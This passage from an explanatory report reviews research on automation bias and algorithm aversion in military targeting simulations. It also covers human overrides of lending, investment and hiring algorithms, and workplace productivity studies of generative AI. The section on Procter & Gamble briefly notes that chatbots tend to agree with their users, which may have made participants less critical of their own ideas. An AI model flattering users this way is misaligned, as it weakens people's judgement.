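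Cadets also gave more weight than civilians to how well the source had been tested. Using the lower set of figures, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Civilians changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases, respectively. The cadets' response was sensible given the information they had, even though the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

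#### Wrong advice followed, right advice rejected

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias and algorithm aversion in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. They counted it as automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong recommendation, and as algorithm aversion when a participant did not follow a correct one.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
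|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all these rounds, including rounds when the AI was right. The last row includes only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and AI background and attitudes. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

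The aversion rates of 45.1% and 44.4% are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that civilians and cadets were equally averse to AI, and that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce (about 1,560 for civilians and 524 for cadets). The rates therefore appear to include people who had already answered correctly and, when the AI agreed with them, had no different answer to switch to.

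By a rough estimate, cadets rejected about half of the corrections they were offered. This assumes that half of the advice was right and that their first answers were as accurate as during practice. On those assumptions, cadets received right advice in about 258 rounds and had first answered wrongly in about 59 of them, but they switched in 29. The same calculation for civilians gives about 80%.

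These estimates are uncertain because first answers in the timed rounds may have been more or less accurate than during practice, and the cadets' figure rests on few cases. The calculation also implies that civilians accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice, which is unlikely. If 65% of civilians' first answers were right instead of 52%, the calculation no longer implies this, and civilians would still have rejected 72% of corrections. So cadets may well have been less averse to AI than civilians, contrary to the paper's conclusion. A firm answer would require counting only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant.

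Even then, rejecting a correction would not prove distrust of AI, because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, a participant may have been confident in her first answer.

#### Did military training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped cadets resist wrong advice, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft. Someone who correctly identified four out of five practice aircraft has good reason to trust her own judgement over a contrary recommendation, whether or not she has studied AI.

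The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment removes only part of any difference in skill. Cadets may also have tried harder, because an instructor had invited them or because the task resembled their future work, and that could explain both their practice scores and their resistance to wrong advice.

Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and by May 2025 many students had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. But they also write that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher AI scores. American civilian students tested in 2025 would have been a better comparison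 group.

The existing comparison shows that this group of future officers was less easily misled than a group of young civilians, but not why. Researchers could isolate the effect of training by randomly assigning some cadets to take an AI course before the test and others to take it afterwards.

The experiment also did not test omission errors, in which people overlook threats that an AI fails to flag, because participants who received no recommendation could not revise their answers.

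### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to an actual targeting decision. The researchers built a detailed replica of a military targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants considered simulated strikes based on intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the question is whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and unclear accountability.

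Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people rather than AI. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property). The researchers describe this as strong evidence of algorithm aversion and found no evidence of automation bias.

The researchers also tested whether explanation changes this preference. Shereshevsky reports that the gap between AI and human intelligence disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on security expert Bruce Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026), the strike scenarios in the second experiment included three items of source data.

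This effect has at least two explanations. Participants who can examine the evidence for a target have less need to judge its source, so the label "AI" would matter less. But extra detail can also make a recommendation more persuasive without making it easier to check. An experiment could test between these explanations by including some recommendations that the source data contradict. If the extra detail helps participants judge, they should approve more of the sound strikes and fewer of the unsound ones.

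### Is it a mistake to approve fewer strikes?

Each answer in the aircraft task was right or wrong. *Black Box Warfare* instead compares participants' trust in two sources of intelligence, AI and human analysts. If both sources are equally reliable and provide the same information, they deserve equal trust, but a gap does not show whether participants trusted the AI too little or the human analysts too much.

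Officers who prefer intelligence from human analysts could still show automation bias, because they could be trusting both the analysts and the AI too much. Suppose 60 of every 100 proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 70 when an AI proposes them and 80 when analysts do. The officers trust the AI less, but they still approve at least ten unjustified strikes on its advice.

The gap can widen at higher stakes even if participants don't distrust AI more. Suppose an officer thinks a target has a 93% chance of being genuine when an analyst identifies it and an 88% chance when the AI does. If hitting the wrong target is three times as bad as missing a real one, she should strike when the probability exceeds 75%, so she approves both. If more civilians are nearby and a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed target, the threshold rises to 91%. She now approves the analyst's target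 and refuses the AI's, although her opinion of the AI has not changed.

Her refusal is a mistake only if she lacks a good reason to rate the AI five points lower. A commander can question a human analyst about a report's sources and hold the analyst responsible for errors. If the AI provides no explanation and the commander has seen no test results, some extra doubt is reasonable. The doubt would be aversion if she ignored test results showing that the AI was at least as reliable as the analysts.

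The law of war treats the two possible errors differently. As Shereshevsky explains, it prohibits intentional attacks on civilians but does not require a commander to strike a lawful military target. Refusing can still cause military and human harm, for example if a launcher she spares later fires at a city. The experiment shows that the source of intelligence affects approval of strikes. To learn whether AI advice leads to better or worse strikes, researchers would need scenarios in which they know which targets are genuine and how much harm each strike would do.

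### From experiments to combat

Other experiments on lethal decisions have produced different results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation and then consider a robot's advice. Participants reversed their decisions in most cases where the robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random, and this made their decisions much less accurate.

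This is compatible with *Black Box Warfare* because the two studies measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people would abandon their own uncertain judgment when a robot disagreed. *Black Box Warfare* tested whether the source of intelligence mattered to Israeli participants who had not yet formed a judgment of their own. An officer could prefer a human analyst's report to an AI's and still give in to an AI that contradicts what she thinks she saw.

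Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and recorded what they did, rather than relying on surveys alone. AI input had no detectable effect in either direction, apparently because participants were confident in what they could see for themselves. The researchers warn against assuming that the same would be true on a real battlefield. An intelligence officer who approves targets from a headquarters may also lack a direct view of them.

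Surveys about trust are less direct evidence of behaviour. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), for example, studies what shapes US servicemembers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. The cadets scored slightly higher than civilians on the general index of trust in AI but followed incorrect AI advice less often, which shows why trust and reliance need to be measured separately.

None of these experiments could reproduce the fear, exhaustion and grief of war, or the consequences for an officer who lets an enemy escape. Participants also knew that researchers would see their answers, which may have made them more careful. Press reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, describe some approvals taking as little as 20 seconds. That speed is hard to reconcile with strong algorithm aversion, but orders or workload could explain it.

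Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army instructs its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the instructions rather than from any individual's bias. In the experiments, participants decided alone, with no superior to tell them how much checking was enough.

None of the three main experiments depended on the skill of a particular AI model, so better models do not make their results obsolete. But people's expectations of AI have probably changed since 2022, and soldiers who use a system every day will form their own view of its accuracy.

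## Human overrides in lending, investment advice and hiring

The participants in the aircraft experiments had little besides a picture to help them judge the AI's advice. A loan officer can interview the applicant and may learn something that the model didn't have. If she then departs from the model's recommendation, her decision is an override. She may reverse a recommended approval or refusal, or change the amount, interest rate or length of the loan.

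### When an override pays

Overrides can improve decisions when people have soft information, meaning knowledge about a case that is not in the algorithm's data. Suppose a lending model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 15%. With the costs used earlier ($10,000 for a default and $1,000 for wrongly refusing a good borrower), the bank should refuse anyone whose risk is above about 9%. In the interview, the loan officer learns that the applicant has just won a large contract. If such news is half as common among future defaulters as among good borrowers, the applicant's risk falls to 8%, and approving the loan costs the bank about $110 less on average than refusing it.

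Now suppose she approves him because he seems pleasant, and pleasant applicants default as often as anyone else. His risk of default is still 15%, and approving him costs the bank about $650 on average. In cases like this one, the bank would break even only if about six in seven overrides were based on real information.

Overrides can also reflect prejudice. On his research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the information systems researcher Tian Lu reports that he and his co-authors found that evaluators at a microlender favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about who repays. In simulations, removing either source of bias made lending fairer and more profitable.

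Incentives can distort overrides too. If an officer's bonus depends on how many loans she approves, she gains from a doubtful approval and the bank bears any loss.

### The outcomes that lenders never see

A bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes, so it can check a loan officer's approvals but not her refusals. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $10,000 on each default, and an officer goes against the model's advice to approve 100 applicants and refuse another 100. If eight of the approved applicants default, those loans still earn the bank $12,000 (92 × $1,000 − 8 × $10,000). Her manager might nevertheless conclude that the approvals were bad, because only 3% of the bank's other borrowers default. The refusals are harder to judge, because the bank's records don't show how many of those applicants would have defaulted. If 30 would have, she saved the bank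 $230,000, and if none would have, she cost it $100,000.

Researchers can get around this gap by randomly assigning applications to people or software, by giving some lenders more freedom than others, or by using old loans whose outcomes they already know. If none of these is possible, they have to estimate what would have happened under the model's decision.

### Human and automated underwriting of car loans

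The largest randomized comparison comes from one of the ten biggest US car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) uses the lender's random assignment of each application to either its software or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. The experiment compared human underwriters with software and did not include underwriters advised by software, so it measures what the lender gained or lost by using human judgment instead of software.

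Loans approved by people had a profit rate of 26.4%. The rate on the software's loans was 2.7 percentage points, or about 10%, higher. The software's borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default and paid 0.44 points more in interest.

Part of the difference came from incentives. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, and this lender placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers' loans above 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win business could offer a risky borrower a loan just below that limit at a competitive rate. Jansen and colleagues found that, just below the limit, human underwriters approved riskier borrowers than the software did and charged them less. The software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years, and the gap in profit rates widened to 7.5 points.

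The other part came from difficult cases. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse than the software on complex, risky ones. Some researchers had expected the opposite, because an experienced underwriter can consider details that a formula ignores.

These figures describe profit per loan. A lender that charges more may win fewer loans, so its total profit need not rise by 10%.

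### Suppliers who know their customers

Human discretion did better in an experiment with lenders who dealt directly with their borrowers. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 suppliers that lent to business customers by letting them pay later. The suppliers averaged more than 7,000 such customers each and subscribed to a platform whose neural network scored every customer and recommended a credit limit.

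On November 30, 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for adjusting the recommended limit and told them to move it if they had private information about a customer. The other half still saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

Before the slider appeared, suppliers already deviated from the recommendations by 62% on average. Afterwards, this deviation grew by 18% more among suppliers who had the slider than among those who did not. Suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total, but moved credit towards customers with lower scores. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, which suggests that they mainly used the slider to give more credit to customers they thought the model had underrated.

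Over the next three months, payment behaviour and credit scores improved more among customers of the suppliers with sliders. However, credit risk improved only for private firms with no public accounts and no presence on social media. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for private firms that used social media. Costello and colleagues conclude that software can now use many of the sources that once gave a well-connected lender an advantage.

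When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with sliders took on worse credit risks but also received more orders. A bank that judged such overrides by defaults alone would count them as mistakes, but a supplier may sensibly accept some late payments in return for sales.

The experiment did not test the model alone, because both groups could depart from it to some extent. The platform also did not record how suppliers moved the slider, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. But suppliers received the slider at random, so the results are good evidence that extra discretion caused the changes.

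*Second Opinions* (2026) also found that human reviewers can add information. LendingClub, an American online lender, prices loans with an algorithm and then randomly selects some borrowers for a person to verify. Reviewed borrowers paid higher interest rates than unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles, and the size of the increase helped predict default beyond the algorithm's estimate. This shows that the reviewers could recognise risk the algorithm had missed, but it doesn't show whether the reviews earned more than they cost.

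### Disagreeing at the right time

In 2026, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an article from Arizona State University's ASU News, reported that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when "encouraged to critically evaluate" AI recommendations. The underlying paper, *The Power of Disagreement* (2025) by Hongchang Wang, Yingjie Zhang and Tian Lu, tested something different.

The evaluators first judged each loan application alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. None of the four conditions involved encouraging people to disagree. Final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Showing the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of working together when evaluators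 had rich information but reduced it when they had limited information.

Evaluators' overrides were most useful when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other or its recommendation. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant while listing a steady income and low debts among its main reasons. Evaluators were more likely to reject such recommendations, and more likely to be right when they did. Those who merely judged applicants differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more often but did not make better decisions.

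Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections. These mainly helped good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, without significantly increasing risky approvals. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. An employer who read only the opening of the university's article might urge staff to challenge the algorithm more often, which could lead to worse decisions.

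In a separate experiment, Lu and his colleagues tested encouragement by reminding microloan evaluators that they were the main decision-makers. The reminder led evaluators to process information more deeply and feel more responsible. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* reports that it did not reduce the quality of their decisions, but does not report an improvement.

A companion paper by Lu and Zhang, *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), found a narrower benefit in an experiment at a large Asian microlender. Evaluators reduced defaults below the level of the machine alone only when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. With both, they noticed connections between new details and facts they had previously overlooked, and some of these connections helped them correct the machine's mistakes.

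The two papers differ on whether people add value with limited information or without explanations. In both, explanations help most when a person has other information to check them against.

### A lender that tried all three arrangements

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers alone made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back, with the AI advising them. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their risk. The company also wanted to reach businesses for which soft information was more important. Because of these market changes, comparing its profits across the three periods would not show which arrangement was best.

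*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. For each application, the AI analysed more than 20,000 variables and recommended approval or refusal, as well as an amount, interest rate and term. The company then randomly assigned the application to an officer, who met the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision.

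The officers changed many of the AI's recommendations. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample. On average, officers also lent more, for longer and at lower rates than it suggested.

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Annual interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
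| Profit per loan | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

By this estimate, officers increased profit by about 9%. The average gain was only 0.2% of the amount lent, and the officers reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

#### How the researchers estimated the AI's profit

The company knows what borrowers repaid under the officers' terms, but not what they would have repaid under the AI's. Chen and colleagues assumed customers would have borrowed in proportion to their credit limits and repaid or defaulted as they did in reality. For loans the AI approved, they used its recommended interest rate. For loans it refused, they assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate.

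In the paper's worked example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, but the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The customer borrowed 100,000 yuan, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. Under the AI's terms, the customer would have borrowed 50,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the company would have earned 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the amount lent.

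The officer earned more in this example only because she lent more. Her loan earned 5.9% of the amount lent, compared with 7% under the AI's terms. On average, officers also raised credit limits more than profit, by 27% compared with 9%. Their larger loans help if the company has spare money, but less so if it could have lent the extra to other customers.

#### What could bias the estimate

The finance researcher Miao Liu criticised the assumption about defaults most strongly. In a discussion of the paper, also titled *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu (2026) points out that a larger loan can itself cause a default. If an officer doubles the recommended amount and the borrower can't repay, the calculation also counts a default under the AI's smaller loan. It therefore misses some of the most damaging overrides.

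The same problem affects borrowers the AI would have refused. Suppose an officer lends one of them twice the amount the AI listed and the company loses 30,000 yuan. The AI would have avoided the loss, but the calculation assigns it a loss of about 15,000, which makes the officer's mistake look only half as bad as it was.

The calculation also favours the AI by counting business from customers who would have gone to a competitor if the company had charged the AI's higher rates. The average gain is only 0.2%, so these errors could change its size or even turn it into a loss.

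Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only loans without a default, and most of their results held. But that check leaves out the loans to which Liu's objection applies. A better reason to expect the bias to be limited is that the company almost always recovered the money it had lent, partly by pressuring borrowers through their relatives and business contacts.

The sample also contains no refused applications, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping them. The company said officers rarely refused loans the AI had approved. Liu suggests checking how often they did, since the omission would matter little at under 5% of cases but much more at 20–30%. He expects the omission to exaggerate the value of soft information if officers approve doubtful applicants mainly when they have heard something favourable about them.

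#### Which overrides made money

The study is more informative about when officers did well or badly than about their average effect. Chen and colleagues compared loans with and without certain features, using the officers' written notes to identify soft information. In the table, a change of +0.46 means the officers' contribution to profit was higher by 0.46% of the amount lent. The researchers estimated each figure separately, so the figures cannot be added together.

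| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Change in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flows | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |
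| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals that day | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other institutions | 38.3% | −1.47 |

Loans did worse when the officer came from the borrower's home province, which points to favouritism, even though such an officer might be expected to understand the borrower better. The company assigned applications at random, so officers could not have chosen these borrowers.

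Chen and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion because, they argue, officers should know the AI is better at weighing several debts. Officers may equally have found these cases hard. The loan data don't show whether an officer distrusted the AI or misjudged the borrower.

In July 2024, the company began weighting default rates and the number of approvals equally in officers' evaluations. Afterwards, family support and business prospects became more valuable sources of information, and the loss from shared origins was no longer significant. But the losses linked to multiple debts, busy hours and falling behind colleagues grew. The company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the new evaluation may not have caused all of these changes.

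### A banker's final say on investment advice

Overrides can also affect whether customers follow advice. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They used past loans with known outcomes, so they could score every recommendation, including those against investing.

In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, before and after seeing a risk rating from an AI that was 73% accurate in tests. Their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). With so few bankers, the result is compatible with their being from about 8 points less accurate than the AI to about 2 points more accurate.

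The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Since the only choices were to invest or not, one side had to be right each time. A net loss of 3 points implies that the bankers were right in about 45% of these disagreements. Their overrides therefore did little harm on average, but there is no evidence that the bankers knew anything useful that the AI didn't. They saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and could not talk to the borrower.

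In the second stage, 130 customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, then received advice and decided again. One group received the AI's advice, a second received advice from a banker working with the AI, and a third received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker. A lottery determined which customers were paid according to their choices.

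Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The effect was about 21 points for riskier loans and was not statistically significant for safer ones. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, 79% of decisions matched the advice when a banker was involved, compared with 68% when it came from the AI alone.

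Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who knew she had used AI, so the combination of two sources does not seem to have attracted them. In a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that the banker's involvement mainly increased emotional trust rather than confidence in the advice's accuracy.

Following the advice helped here because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by about 45%. They calculated this using logarithms, which give great weight to avoiding near-total losses, so customers' total winnings did not necessarily rise by 45%. Customers also received the bankers' most common recommendation, which removed many individual errors that a real customer with one banker would face.

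A banker's approval helped in this experiment by making the advice more persuasive. If approval doesn't also make advice more accurate, it could do harm, because customers will follow bad advice more often too.

Letting customers make the final decision may reduce their returns only slightly. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a study by Bianchi and Brière of an automated adviser that alerted investors when their portfolios had drifted from their targets. Investors could ignore its alerts, but those who used the adviser rebalanced more often and earned higher returns. Full automation would have earned them only slightly more.

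### Managers who overruled hiring tests

Like banks, employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, examined 15 companies that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still choose whom to hire.

After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Employees left sooner if they were hired by managers who more often chose an applicant rated yellow while one rated green was available. If these managers had been using good soft information, their exceptions should have improved retention.

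The companies later hired some of the green applicants whom managers had passed over, and these people tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. This is better evidence than comparing managers alone, since managers who make many exceptions may work in places where it is hard to keep staff. But length of employment is only one measure of a good hire, and the results may not apply to jobs that require more judgment.

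Later experiments suggest why managers keep overruling such tools. In a study of 754 managers by Dargnies and colleagues, also summarised in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, 34% delegated hiring to an algorithm. Many had overestimated their own skill, and when managers received feedback on how well they had hired, the share who delegated rose to 50%.

### Why human input helps in some studies and hurts in others

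People did worst on the car lender's complex loans but helped most with the suppliers' obscure business customers, probably because these cases were difficult in different ways. A complex car loan requires combining many facts in a file, which software does well. An obscure business has few facts on file, and a supplier who deals with it every month may know more than the software. The Chinese officers' results fit this explanation, because they lost money on borrowers with several debts and made money when they learned something in an interview.

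A field experiment outside finance had a similar result. Kesavan and colleagues found that, at an American car-parts chain, letting people adjust an inventory algorithm's input forecasts raised profits by 4.92%. The gains were largest for high-margin products and those with little sales history, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

In many of the laboratory experiments in which teams did worse than the AI alone, people had no information that the AI lacked, so their overrides could help only if they interpreted the same evidence better than the AI. The savings bankers were in this position, and they gained nothing on average. Even a well-informed officer can lower returns if her employer pays her for winning business.

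To benefit from soft information, people also need to give their own forecast more weight when they have such information than when they don't. In experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people tended to average their own forecast and the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 10%, a loan officer puts it at 30%, and she always settles on the midpoint, 20%. She may be giving the model too much weight if she knows about a lawsuit it missed, and is probably giving it too little if she has only read the same file. Telling participants which facts the algorithm had considered helped them distinguish the two situations.

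The Chinese lender's AI used methods such as gradient boosting, which finds patterns in tables of data but can't interview an applicant. A language model of late 2026 could ask many of the officers' questions and add the answers to the file, turning some soft information into hard information. Officers might still be better at judging whether a promise of family support is sincere, but these studies did not compare them with such a system.

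Applicants' use of language models can also affect evaluators' decisions. In another experiment described in *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model. When the share was 15–30%, evaluators approved more of the good borrowers without an increase in defaults. When it was 60–75%, the applications became so similar that evaluators found them less informative, put in less effort and made worse decisions.

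## From gains on tasks to economic results

Several of the lending studies measured profit directly. Studies of generative AI at work more often measure how fast or how well people complete a task, but doing a task faster or better does not always make a firm more productive. A credit report that an analyst writes in half the time may wait just as long for approval, or may have been unnecessary.

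### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Between May and July 2024, each spent a day developing product ideas for their own business unit, knowing that managers would see the best proposals. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without a tool based on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July sessions). Experts then scored the proposals for quality without knowing which had involved AI.

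| Who developed the proposal | Proposals | Quality compared with individuals without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 154 | – |
| Pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 |
| Individual with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI raised individuals' scores by 0.37 standard deviations, or about 10%. Pairs also scored higher with AI than without it, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). In an early analysis, individuals with AI spent 16% less time on the task than individuals without it, and pairs with AI spent 13% less. No proposals came from AI alone, so the experiment can show augmentation but not synergy.

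Each individual or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. People made this choice in every group, and those with AI may not have asked it for help choosing. Pairs without AI chose their highest-rated idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% expected by chance. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which may have made participants less critical, and people may find it harder to judge ideas they did not think of themselves. Participants with AI still chose better ideas on average, because AI had improved all five.

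The experts' scores do not measure sales, and the researchers could not observe which ideas the company later developed. The researchers suggest that even a modest increase in the chance of finding a successful product could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That is plausible for a company of this size, but the experiment did not test it. AI also did not significantly change how feasible the experts thought the proposals were.

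### Customer support and small businesses

In customer support, the number of problems that staff solve is itself the output. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 support agents at a large business software company that gradually introduced an assistant based on GPT-3. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less skilled agents resolved 30% more. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

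A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found much smaller effects. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support agents with less than a year's experience. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an assistant, based on Alibaba's Qwen models, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify the problem by 7.9% but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%.

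Most of this gap arises because identifying the problem takes up little of each chat. It took about 36 seconds of an average chat of nearly eight minutes, so a 7.9% reduction saved less than three seconds. Agents also replied faster later in the chat, which brought the full saving to about five seconds. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Using them in every chat would have shortened chats by an estimated 4.1%.

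Customers gave slightly higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, but those customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Among the agents with the best ratings before the experiment, the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. These agents spent more time in other chats when they used it, which may have interrupted their work on the customer's problem.

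*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing what AI does for a whole business. The researchers randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan small business owners an adviser based on GPT-4, which they could consult through WhatsApp, and gave the others a business guide. The researchers then surveyed the owners about revenue and profits for two months.

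*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that an AI adviser had no detectable average effect on business performance. In the final version, owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. This is the opposite of the pattern in customer support, where the least skilled workers gained most.

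The two groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker performers were especially likely to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise more, which can lose money if the business has some other problem. Stronger performers found changes that suited their businesses, such as alternative power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. A support agent can often tell within minutes whether a suggestion has worked, but a shop owner who lowers her prices may not know for months.

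### Slower and faster programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI on programmers' ordinary work by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

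This result applies to experts working on large, mature projects with high standards, where AI had less to add. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, developers were increasingly using tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out multi-step tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

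Neither estimate rules out zero, and METR considers both very weak evidence. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably saved the most time, and METR thinks the true gain was larger.

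### Where the gains go

Suppose a business loan takes a bank ten hours of staff time. AI reduces the time needed to write the credit report by 40%, but the reviewer needs an extra half hour to check the AI's claims against the file. (The numbers are invented.)

| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Write the credit report | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Review the report | 1.5 | 2.0 |
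| Approve the loan and prepare the contract | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.5 |

The 40% saving on one step becomes a 5% saving on the whole process. In general, if a step takes up a share *f* of the total time, AI reduces that step by a share *s*, and extra checking adds a share *c* of the original total, then

overall time saved = *f* × *s* − *c*

which here gives 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.05. Even if AI could write a perfect report instantly and nobody needed to check it more closely, the bank would save at most 25%.

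The number of loans may not rise. If the bank's analysts could write 30 reports a week and can now write 50, but its lawyers can prepare only 20 contracts, the bank still completes 20 loans a week. It benefits only if it gives the analysts other useful work, employs fewer of them or prepares contracts faster.

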